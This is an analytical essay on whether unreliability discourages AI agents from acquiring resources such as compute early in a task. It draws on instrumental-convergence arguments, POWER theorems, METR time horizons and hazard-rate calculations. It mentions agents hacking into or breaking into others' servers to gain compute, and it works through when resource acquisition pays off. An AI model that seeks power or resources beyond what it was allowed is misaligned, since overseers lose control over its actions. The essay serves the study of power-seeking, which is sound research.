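# Unreliability as a discount on early acquisition by AI agents

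## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and looking things up, and choosing its next action based on the results. On a long task, an agent can often acquire resources that would help it later, such as money, access to accounts, information or computing power ("compute"), but acquiring them takes effort now. Agents also fail partway through long tasks. This suggests that an unreliable agent has less reason than a reliable one to acquire these resources early, because it is more likely to fail before they become useful.

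Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agent has ten hours to convert a large program from one programming language to another, and that it earns credit for each file it converts. On the machine it starts with, it converts six files an hour, because it spends much of its time waiting for tests to finish. It could instead spend the first hour obtaining more compute and convert eight files an hour from then on. If it works for the full ten hours, obtaining the compute raises its total from 60 files to 72. But the two totals are equal only after four hours, at 24 files each. If the agent breaks down after three hours, perhaps because it has corrupted the code beyond repair or is stuck repeating a command that does not work, it will have converted 16 files with the extra compute, compared with 18 without it.

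So the value of the compute depends on how long the agent is likely to last. The more likely the agent is to break down early, the less the later benefit should count against the hour spent to get it, much as a payment due in ten years is worth less today than the same payment due tomorrow.

### The four premises

1. The benefit comes late. An acquisition costs something at the start and helps only afterwards. In the example the cost falls in the first hour and the agent needs three more to earn it back.
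2. The agent may fail first. There is a real chance that the agent breaks down between paying the cost and collecting the benefit.
3. Failure forfeits the benefit. Once the agent has broken down, the extra compute does nothing more for it, and nothing it gained carries over to a later attempt.
4. The agent's behaviour tracks expected return, which is the average reward over all the ways an attempt might go, each weighted by its probability. An agent might do this by estimating its own chances and planning around them, or training might have favoured the habits that earned more on average.

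The expected returns in the example can be worked out by assuming that a working agent is equally likely to break down at any moment, with a 50% chance of doing so over any two hours. An agent that starts converting at once then finishes about 17 files on average before it breaks down or runs out of time, while an agent that gets the compute first finishes about 16. If the chance of breaking down is instead 50% over ten hours, the agent that starts at once averages 43 files and the one that gets the compute first averages 50. Getting the compute takes an hour and gives the same speed-up in both cases, so the better plan changes only because the agent is more reliable.

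The premises support the conclusion that unreliability lowers the value of early acquisition, especially when the payoff is slow to arrive, but doesn't always eliminate it. Even the less reliable of these two agents would benefit from getting the compute if that took ten minutes instead of an hour, since it would finish about 21 files on average instead of 17.

### Instrumental convergence and delay

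Whether an agent seeks compute matters because of a claim that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, which is that very different final goals favour many of the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. His stock example, which he also presented in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More energy and matter would help the robot pursue that goal even though they are not part of it, and the same holds for almost any other goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the claim. He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent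 agents are likely to pursue them. He listed staying in operation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources.

These are all means, and they take time and resources before they bring any benefit. How much benefit they bring depends on how much future is left. In his talk, Omohundro pointed out that a system which improves its own algorithms performs better from then on, and almost any one-off effort is small compared with the gains over an endless future. If the same system has only two more hours to run, the improvement has to make up for that effort within two hours. Bostrom allowed for something like this in a footnote on why even an agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, where he mentioned "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment". He also thought that the investment might often not be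 worthwhile for agents without easy ways of acquiring or using resources.

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about delay. He argues that an AI system will seek power as a means to something else only if it cares about consequences far enough ahead for it to get the power and then use it. For example, an agent with a coding task due in ten minutes might benefit in principle from hacking into extra compute, but it might not have time. The time horizon required depends on how quickly the agent can get the power and use it, though Carlsmith expects the most worrying kinds of power-seeking to take a fair amount of patience.

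The argument from unreliability replaces the deadline in Carlsmith's example with a breakdown. Either one cuts off whatever the agent would have gained later. An agent can know a deadline in advance, but at best it knows the odds of a breakdown. Another of Carlsmith's conditions, that the agent be coherent enough over time to carry out the plan it chose, is closer to unreliability. He had in mind agents that drift to other priorities, but an agent that breaks down also leaves its plan unfinished.

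The mathematical work on power-seeking also accounts for delay through the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) treats power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. It proves one group of its results for a discount factor of exactly 1, where a reward counts the same however late it comes, and then shows by continuity that an action that strictly seeks power at 1 also does so at values sufficiently close to 1. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), how far an action seeks power depends on the discount factor. The best policies for a factor near 0 might tend to gather power that is useful soon, and those for a factor near 1 power that is useful in the long run. If a chance of failure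 works like a lower discount factor, unreliability moves an agent away from the values at or near 1 for which the long-run results hold.

### Terms

In this argument, "failure" means reaching a point after which the agent earns nothing more from the attempt. An agent that mistypes a command, reads the error message and tries again has made a mistake but has not failed. The hazard rate, the survival curve and the half-life all describe failure in this sense. The examples below continue the file-conversion case, with an agent that acts about 60 times an hour and has a 50% chance of lasting ten hours.

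| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step | One action by the agent | Editing a file, or running the tests once |
| Run | One whole attempt at a task, from first step to last | The ten-hour attempt, about 600 steps |
| Acquisition | An action that gains means useful for many goals, at a cost in steps or otherwise | Spending the first hour on getting more compute |
| Side cost | A cost of acquisition that counts directly in reward, apart from the steps it takes | A charge for compute that comes off the agent's score |
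| Running reward | Reward that the agent collects step by step for as long as it keeps going | Credit for each converted file |
| All-or-nothing task | A task that pays only if the whole of it succeeds | No credit unless the entire program works in the new language |
| Hazard rate, h | The chance of failing for good at the next step or minute, given no such failure so far | h = 0.0012: of 10,000 runs still going, about 12 fail at the next step |
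| Survival curve, S(t) | The probability of not yet having failed for good after t steps or minutes | S(300) = 0.71: 71% of runs get past step 300 |
| Half-life | With a constant hazard rate, the length over which survival falls by half | 600 steps: half of all runs last that long, and a quarter would last 1,200 |
| Discount factor, γ | The number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay | γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts as 0.37 |
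| 50% horizon | The task length, in skilled human working time, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50% | 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 |
| 80% horizon | The same, at a predicted success rate of 80% | 15 minutes for the same model |

Acquisition is a neutral term here. It covers both an agent asking its operator for a larger budget and an agent breaking into somebody else's servers.

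Some training methods use the discount factor, as well as some analyses. *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning (rewarding what works so that the model does more of it), shows that inserting a turn into a run multiplies all later rewards by another factor of γ. If two runs are equally successful, the longer one therefore receives less reward.

### Compounding, and what a horizon measures

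Small chances of failure add up quickly over a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work on long tasks, gives the textbook model: if each step carries the same chance of error, and the errors are independent of one another, then the probability of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that gets through each step with probability 0.99 gets through two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and through 100 with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

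0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

With a 99% chance of success at each step, 37% of runs survive 100 steps. At 99.9%, 90% do, and the half-life rises from 69 steps to 693. Doubling the length of a run squares its chance of survival, so 37% at 100 steps becomes 13% at 200. The model treats any error as the end of the run, so "error" here has to mean a failure the agent cannot recover from.

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to tests of real agents, but measured task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's chance of success depends only on the task's total length, whether the task is treated as one hour of work or as six ten-minute pieces. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and the 80% horizon is about a third of that.

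The horizons come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. They then run the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fit a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80% respectively. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research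 were also getting harder to measure.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. METR rejects outright the reading that the agent can work alone for two hours. The measure is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon also does not measure how long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would write and revise.

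A hazard rate per minute of human work is therefore different from a hazard rate per step or per minute of running time. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of two hours, and it gets through a two-hour task in 30 minutes and 50 steps. Its half-life is then 120 minutes of human work, 30 minutes of running time, or 50 steps at a hazard rate of about 1.4% each. If this agent ran for an hour to get extra compute, it would use up two half-lives, and three runs in four would fail before the compute arrived.

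## How a chance of failure works as a discount rate

An agent with a constant hazard rate h gets through t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. A reward r that lies t steps ahead is then worth (1 − h)ᵗ × r on average, because the agent collects r if it lasts that long and nothing if it doesn't. Adding up the rewards that a plan would bring gives the plan's expected return:

r₀ + (1 − h) × r₁ + (1 − h)² × r₂ + (1 − h)³ × r₃ + …

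An agent that never fails, but discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, values the same plan at

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + γ³ × r₃ + …

If γ = 1 − h, the two sums match term by term, so an agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step ranks its plans exactly as a perfectly reliable agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would.

The match holds on average but not in single runs. A reward of 100 that is 69 steps away counts as about 50 for both agents. The reliable agent always gets the full 100 but gives it half the weight, whereas the unreliable one gets 100 in about half of its runs and nothing in the rest.

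Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, prove the equality for every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions. They use a continuous-time hazard rate, λ, so γ = e^(−λ). A 1% chance of failure per step (h = 0.01) gives a λ of about 0.01005, and the two are nearly equal whenever the hazard rate is low.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long read γ this way. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, lists "a probability of living another step" as one interpretation of γ, along with an interest rate and a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite. Dewanto and Gallagher's *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the examples of an engine failure and a person shutting down a robot. It also notes that a single γ implies the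 same chance of stopping whatever the agent does, which may be inaccurate where stopping depends on the agent's situation or actions. An agent that can choose between a safe command and a risky one partly controls its own hazard rate, and no fixed discount factor can capture that.

Economists applied the idea to people much earlier. According to Aase (2012), Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) was among the first works to model a consumer who plans without knowing how long they will live. In the model, as Milevsky (2011) describes it in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, what the consumer enjoys at time t counts only if they are still alive, and it is multiplied by e^(−ρt), where ρ measures impatience. Averaging over the possible dates of death gives each moment a weight of e^(−ρt) × S(t), where S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t.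 *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out impatience and discounts the future by survival probabilities alone, which is the case closest to an agent whose only reason to hurry is that it might fail.

When an agent has both reasons to discount, the two factors multiply. If training gave an agent a discount factor of 0.995 and the agent also has a 1% chance of failing at each step, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.985.

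### How long a larger payoff is worth waiting for

Suppose the agent can take a payoff of 1 now, or spend a steps on an acquisition and then take a payoff of m. Waiting brings m if the agent survives and nothing if it fails, so its expected return is m × S(a). The agent should wait only if

m × S(a) > 1

If the acquisition would triple the payoff, for example, the agent needs a better than one-in-three chance of surviving the wait. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives the same condition in a general form and applies it to choices in biology, economics and machine learning. The ratio of the later reward to the earlier one has to exceed the accumulated discount over the delay. The paper also warns anyone trying to measure impatience that slowly growing rewards produce the same choices as steep discounting. An agent that turns down an acquisition might therefore have a low S(a),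 or little use for what it would gain.

The rule holds for any survival curve. If the hazard rate h is constant, S(a) = (1 − h)ᵃ, so the longest delay worth accepting is ln(m) / −ln(1 − h), or very nearly ln(m)/h. This equals log₂(m) half-lives, since the half-life is about ln(2)/h.

| Payoff multiplied by | Longest worthwhile delay, in half-lives | In steps, at h = 1% | In steps, at h = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
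| 1.1 | 0.14 | 9 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 40 | 405 |
| 2 | 1 | 69 | 693 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 229 | 2,301 |

A larger payoff justifies surprisingly little extra delay. Raising the payoff from double to tenfold makes the worthwhile delay only 3.3 times as long, whereas cutting the hazard rate to a tenth makes every delay in the table ten times as long.

If the hazard rate is constant, only the extra delay matters here. When the smaller payoff is 50 steps away and the larger one is 50 + a steps away, the agent has to survive the first 50 steps to get either, so the chance of doing so cancels out. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant hazard rate produces a memoryless survival curve, where the chance of lasting another a steps doesn't depend on how many the agent has already completed. If the hazard rate changes over time, the agent has to use its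 chance of surviving the extra steps given that it has reached step 50, which is S(50 + a)/S(50).

Pathworld, an environment Fedus and colleagues built to test their agents, shows how the best choice changes with reliability. The agent picks one of several paths and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path 1 takes one step and gives a reward of 1, path 2 takes four steps and gives 2, path 3 takes nine steps and gives 3, and so on, so the length is the square of the reward. The hazard rate, or chance of dying per step, varied between attempts in their experiments, but the best path is easy to calculate when the rate is constant. It is path 2 (four steps) at a hazard rate of 10%, path 7 (49 steps) at 1%, and path 22 (484 steps) at 0.1%. The best length is roughly inversely proportional to the hazard rate, but the reward grows only as the square root of the length.

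### Running reward

Many acquisitions raise an agent's rate of earning rather than the size of a single prize. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it fails, with no fixed end to the run. At a constant hazard rate h, a run lasts 1/h steps on average, or 100 steps at 1%, so starting work at once earns about 1/h. If the agent first spends a steps on an acquisition, it earns nothing during those steps and survives them with probability S(a). It can then expect another 1/h steps, because a constant hazard rate doesn't depend on how long the run has already lasted, and it earns m on each. The expected return is therefore m × S(a)/h. This exceeds 1/h only if m × S(a) > 1, so the rule for when the acquisition is worthwhile is the same as before.

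The longest worthwhile delay is therefore again ln(m)/h, or log₂(m) half-lives, so doubling the earning rate justifies a delay of at most one half-life. The benefit lasts only until the agent fails, and after one half-life only half of its runs are left to earn at the doubled rate.

In the file-conversion example, extra compute raised the rate from six files an hour to eight, so m is 1.33 and log₂(m) is 0.415. With a half-life of two hours, the compute is worth at most 50 minutes of delay, so the agent should not spend an hour on it. With a half-life of ten hours and no deadline, it would be worth just over four hours.

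An example in Kaelbling and colleagues' survey shows that the choice of discount factor can change the best action. One route gives a reward of 2 per step after a delay of two steps, another gives 10 per step after five, and the last gives 11 per step after six. At γ = 0.9 their discounted totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the middle route is slightly better than the last. The last route gives 10% more per step but starts one step later, so it is better than the middle route only if 1.1 × γ is more than 1. If γ is the chance of surviving a step, an agent with a 10% chance of failing at each step should take the middle route, and one with a 9% chance should take the last. The first route is best only for an agent with more than a 41% chance of failing at each step.

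Biologists face a similar problem when they ask at what age an animal should stop growing and start to breed. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, an animal has no offspring before maturity and a steady birth rate afterwards, which is higher if it matures later. The animal should keep growing as long as its future birth rate rises faster than the combined rate of mortality and population growth. Population growth has no counterpart within a single run, so an agent should keep acquiring as long as each further step raises its earning rate by a larger percentage than its chance of failing at that step. If every step adds the same amount to the earning rate, the agent should stop after about 1/h steps, where h is the chance of failure per step. If h is 1%, that means about 100 steps, by which time 63% of runs have failed.

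The model also allows for different death rates before and after maturity, and only the rate before maturity discounts the wait. The same is true of an agent. Suppose it has a 1% chance of failing at each step of its ordinary work but 3% at each step of an acquisition, perhaps because it has never opened an account with a cloud provider before. Doubling its earning rate then justifies a delay of only 23 steps, instead of the 69 it would justify if the chance were 1% during the acquisition too. The hazard rate during ordinary work doesn't affect this figure, because it shortens the agent's working life equally whether or not the agent makes the acquisition.

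An agent can also acquire information. Suppose it has a method that earns 0.5 per step and could spend one step testing another, which has a 10% chance of earning 1 per step and otherwise earns nothing. Testing lowers the expected reward on that step by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, but brings an expected gain of 10% × 0.5, or 0.05, on every later step. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the agent expects more than eight further steps, which means a hazard rate below about 11%. Tannira and Bettencourt give the general formula for such problems, under which the test is worth more the closer γ is to 1.

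### Side costs and a fixed end

Two more things affect the decision in practice. The acquisition may have a side cost C, such as a charge for compute, and the run may have to stop after T steps even if nothing goes wrong. If the agent earns w per step at its ordinary rate, the two expected returns are:

- starting work at once: w × [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(T)]
- acquiring first: m × w × [S(a + 1) + … + S(T)] − C

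The agent pays C at the start, so no chance of failure reduces it, while survival probabilities reduce everything the acquisition brings.

Suppose an agent earns one point per step in a run of at most 200 steps. It could spend the first 30 steps on an acquisition that deducts 10 points from its score and doubles its earning rate.

| Chance of failing per step | Half-life | Points from starting at once | Points from acquiring first, before the charge | After the charge |
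| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 181 | 303 | 293 |
| 1% | 69 steps | 86 | 120 | 110 |
| 2% | 34 steps | 48 | 52 | 42 |
| 3% | 23 steps | 32 | 26 | 16 |

At a hazard rate of 3%, the acquisition takes longer than a half-life and loses points even without a deduction for making it. At 2%, it takes slightly less than a half-life and gains about four points, so a 10-point deduction turns it into a net loss. At 1%, the agent could lose up to 34 points to the deduction and still benefit from the acquisition. The 10-point deduction lowers the break-even hazard rate from about 2.25% to about 1.7%.

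The fixed end also shortens the delay worth accepting, because it leaves less time to use what the agent has acquired. For a free acquisition that doubles the earning rate, an agent with a 1% hazard rate should accept up to 56 steps of delay in a 200-step run, or 69 if the run had no end. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, the limit is 95 steps instead of 693. An agent that never failed would accept 100 steps, half the run. So once the half-life is several times longer than the run, the deadline limits the delay much more than the risk of failure does, and further gains in reliability barely change the limit.

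### POWER and the discount factor

The formal work on power-seeking asks how often an agent would want more options if nobody knew its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function R gives each state a reward. If V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total that an agent with reward function R can get by starting from state s, then

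POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward of the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If γ is the chance of surviving a step, the agent can expect γ/(1 − γ) further steps, which is 99 at γ = 0.99. POWER is then the best expected future reward divided by that number, or roughly how well the agent can do per remaining step.

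As a result, a drop in reliability can change which states have the most POWER, but it doesn't lower the POWER of every state. Suppose all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At every γ, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. But if the other state sends the agent straight back, POWER falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to about 0.58 when γ is near 1. This is because a long-lived agent can collect the other state's reward only half of the time, while an agent that is unlikely to survive beyond the next step loses little by being sent back.

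γ also determines which of the paper's theorems apply. One group holds for every γ from 0 to 1. If everything the agent could do after one action has a counterpart among the things it could do after another, and the second action offers something extra as well, then the second tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. "Tends to" has a precise meaning here: for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states agree. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the half to at least three-quarters in one small environment where the agent can avoid a dead end. However, the counterparts have to match in timing too, so an action that reaches its extra options a few steps later doesn't qualify.

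The other group of theorems is proved at γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, so it covers many more environments. Neither group applies directly when an acquisition takes time and the agent may fail, because the delay breaks the match in timing that the first group requires and the chance of failure puts γ below 1. The continuity argument extends the results about POWER to γ close to 1, but not the results about which action is optimal, and it doesn't establish how close γ has to be.

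A small case gives a sense of the numbers. The agent can take one prize now, or wait d steps and then choose the best of three others. Each prize is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, uniformly and independently. Suppose the best of the three is worth M. After discounting it is worth γᵈ × M, and the chance that a uniform draw falls below that value is γᵈ × M itself. The best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. The share of reward functions that favour waiting is therefore

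0.75 × γᵈ

| Chance of failing per step | Share that favour waiting 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps | Longest delay that most favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 26% | 1% | under 0.01% | 3 steps |
| 1% | 68% | 50.2% | 27% | 40 steps |
| 0.1% | 74% | 72% | 68% | 405 steps |

The m × S(a) rule gives the same limit of 40 steps at γ = 0.99 when m = 1.5, which is the ratio of the average best of three prizes (0.75) to the average single prize (0.5). With n prizes instead of three, the share becomes n/(n + 1) × γᵈ. However large n is, fewer than half of these reward functions favour a delay longer than one half-life.

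*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes an example in which delay favours the action with less POWER. One action leads to a choice among three final states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to only two of the three and has a POWER of 2/3. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ approaching 1, the action with less POWER is still optimal two times out of three, because it is faster whenever the agent's favourite is one of the two states that both actions can reach.

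In 2022, Edouard Harris and colleagues calculated how POWER changes with γ in computer experiments. They placed an agent on grids and in mazes, gave each cell a random reward between 0 and 1, found the best policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the results into a map of POWER. At γ = 0.01, all the junctions in a maze had about the same POWER, corridors had less, and dead ends had the least. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre, from which every other cell was at most seven steps away. The pattern was the same on an irregular grid of 220 cells. If γ stands for reliability, the agent with γ = 0.01 has a 99% chance of failing at each step, so it makes sense that only the neighbouring cells matter to it. The agent with γ = 0.99 has a half-life of 69 steps, much longer than it needs to cross the maze. Both gain from having options, but the unreliable agent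 gains only from nearby ones. The only drawback of moving to a better position was the number of steps it took, so the experiments don't cover acquisitions with other drawbacks.

### How far these results predict behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more general approach, without a discount factor or rewards at each step. His agents move through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in an outcome, and they differ in how much they value each outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, any agent that maximises expected value and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the position with the wider range. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome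 to reach that position.

The chance of failing during an acquisition is a risk of this kind. Suppose failure is worth 0 and the stronger position is worth m times as much as the weaker one. Accepting a risk p of failure is then worthwhile when m × (1 − p) > 1. This is the m × S(a) rule again, since 1 − p is the chance of surviving the acquisition. The length of delay worth accepting depends on how large m is, and Tarsney's result ensures only that m is above 1 for such positions.

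He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome wants to be able to rule out the few bad ones, while an agent that cares about only one outcome wants to make that outcome more likely. Which position more agents prefer can depend on which type is more common.

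The 0.75 × γᵈ formula depends on the assumption of uniform draws. Suppose instead that one of the four prizes is worth 1 and the other three are worth nothing. The valuable prize is among the delayed ones in three of the four possible arrangements, so 75% of agents with these values wait, however long the delay. Now suppose three prizes are worth 1 and one is worth nothing. The immediate prize is good in three of the four arrangements, and for any γ below 1, even 0.999999, an agent that can have a good prize now has no reason to wait for an equally good one, so only 25% wait. The discount from unreliability has its clearest effect on agents between these extremes, which would gain something from more options but could do fairly well without them.

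Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to behaviour where an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power helps with almost any goal. He expects it to be much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can get close to absolute power and pursuing it is risky and closes off other options. He would most like to see a calculation of how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and much to lose by failing. He leaves this to future research because it requires well-motivated assumptions about the agent's goals and the drawbacks and risks of seeking power.

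*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the more basic objection that an agent won't necessarily pursue power even if power would help it achieve most of its goals, because agents have several goals at once and aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. The same problem limits what we can infer from a discount. A high hazard rate makes an acquisition less useful to the agent, but whether the agent acquires less depends on how closely its behaviour follows usefulness.

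That is an open question for trained networks, because all the theorems above concern agents that choose optimally. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves its results for optimal policies in finite environments, and it cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in real tasks often can't see the full state of their environment. Its appendix gives an example where the difference between optimal and learned policies changes which position gives an agent more power. From one position, an agent can easily reach two final states. From another it can reach three, but two of those each require finding a single correct action among an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power in the second position, but an agent that has learned by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden actions, so in practice it has more power in the first.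 Similarly, the m in the m × S(a) rule has to be the improvement that the agent would actually get from an acquisition, which for a trained agent may be much smaller than what an ideal planner could get.

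## When unreliability does not discourage acquisition

The sections above assumed that the agent could collect a reward sooner by skipping the acquisition. A high chance of failure then counts against waiting, because the agent may lose a reward that was already within reach. But it also lowers the expected reward from doing the task without the acquisition. Unreliability discourages an acquisition only if it lowers the expected reward more for the plan that includes the acquisition than for the plan that doesn't, and in some common cases it lowers it less. The calculations in this section are original and follow from the definitions above, except where a source is cited.

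### Tasks that pay only at the end

Suppose a task takes N steps and pays 1 if the agent gets through all of them and nothing otherwise. The agent survives each step with probability p. It can start work at once, or first spend a steps on an acquisition that makes the work s times shorter. Its chances of success are:

- starting at once: p^N
- acquiring first: p^(a + N/s)

The smaller exponent gives the better chance, so the agent should acquire whenever a + N/s is less than N, or

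a < N × (1 − 1/s)

This condition doesn't contain p, so a very unreliable agent and a nearly perfect one should make the same choice. For example, if a task takes 100 steps and the agent spends 10 steps on an acquisition that halves the work, it has to survive 60 steps instead of 100.

| Chance of failing per step | Success, starting at once | Success, acquiring first | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
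| 5% | 0.6% | 4.6% | 4.0 |
| 1.27% | 27.9% | 46.5% | 18.6 |
| 1% | 36.6% | 54.7% | 18.1 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 3.7 |

The chance of failure still works like a discount factor here, but it now favours the acquisition, which brings the reward forward from step 100 to step 60. The acquisition adds the most percentage points to the chance of success when the hazard rate is about 1.3% per step (p = 0.987). The least reliable agent gains most in relative terms, because the acquisition makes it almost eight times as likely to succeed.

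In the file-conversion example, the agent does better by getting more compute first if it gets no credit until all 60 files work. The job takes ten hours on the original machine, or eight and a half in total if the agent spends the first hour getting more compute. With a half-life of two hours, its chance of finishing is 3.1% if it starts at once and 5.3% if it gets the compute first. When each file earned credit separately, the same agent did better without the extra compute.

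Many agent tasks are rewarded this way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The reward is zero until the end, and then 1 only if every check passes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before, and counted a chain as complete only if the final code passed every hidden test. Ord's paper on half-lives suggests that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task.

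Other tasks give rewards at several points, so the timing of the earliest rewards matters. With a = 10 and s = 2, an agent that acquires first finishes at step 10 + n/2 the work it would otherwise have finished at step n. Rewards due before step 20 therefore arrive later, and those due after it arrive sooner. If a 100-step task gives a reward every 25 steps, the acquisition brings every reward forward and is worth making at any level of reliability. If the rewards come every 10 steps, the acquisition delays the first one from step 10 to step 15, and an agent with more than about a 9% chance of failing per step should start the task without acquiring first. The discount from unreliability therefore applies to acquisitions that delay some rewards to speed up or enlarge others.

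Reliability matters again if the acquisition carries a deduction, even when the task gives reward only at the end. Suppose the acquisition in the table also deducts 0.1, a tenth of what success is worth, whether or not the agent succeeds. The acquisition is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, which it does only for p between about 0.967 and 0.997. Across this range, the success rate of an agent that starts at once rises from about 4% to a little over 70%. An improving agent first gains a reason to make the acquisition and later loses it, because an agent below the range would usually fail even with the acquisition and one above it usually succeeds without it. With running reward, by contrast, a deduction ruled out the acquisition only for the less reliable agents, because a reliable agent always benefits from a higher earning rate.

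The cancellation also depends on two assumptions about risk. One is that a step of the acquisition is no more dangerous than a step of the work. If the agent has a 3% chance of failing at each step of an unfamiliar acquisition and 1% at each step of its ordinary work, it should spend at most 16 steps on an acquisition that halves a 100-step task, instead of up to 50. Even then, the limit depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two risks, so making the agent ten times safer at both would barely change it.

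The other assumption is that the acquisition reduces exposure to whatever causes failure. Extra compute may shorten an agent's wait for tests without changing the number of edits it has to make. If the agent fails by making bad edits, the compute does not lower its risk of failure, and the steps taken to get the compute add to that risk. By contrast, a script that converts ten files with one command would reduce the number of steps and therefore the chances to fail.

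Biologists have long argued about a similar cancellation. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age* (Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch, 2016) shows that more dangerous surroundings need not lead to faster ageing. That prediction came from a traditional explanation of ageing, which is that few wild animals live to be old, so natural selection hardly acts on how well old bodies work. If an added danger is the same at every age and no strategy can avoid it, it lowers every strategy's growth rate by the same amount, so the best strategy remains the best. Putting more into early offspring and less into upkeep doesn't avoid the danger, because the danger kills offspring too. In Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for when an animal should stop growing, such a danger raises mortality and lowers population growth by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change.

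The result has limits. According to *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, when crowding holds back population growth, extra mortality can favour either shorter or longer lives, depending on whether crowding mainly affects the young or the old. The biological result doesn't carry over directly to an agent's run, but it shows that "few survive to enjoy the benefit" is not enough to establish a discount, which also depends on how the same danger affects the alternative.

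### Acquisitions that make failure less likely

Some acquisitions leave the work as long as before but make it safer. An agent might take a backup, so that corrupting the code costs it an hour instead of the whole run, or obtain a second machine in case the first one crashes. Suppose the acquisition takes a steps at the old hazard rate h and lowers the rate to h′ for the N steps of work. On an all-or-nothing task, the agent should make it if

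(1 − h)^a × (1 − h′)^N > (1 − h)^N

For small hazard rates this is very nearly

a/N < 1 − h′/h

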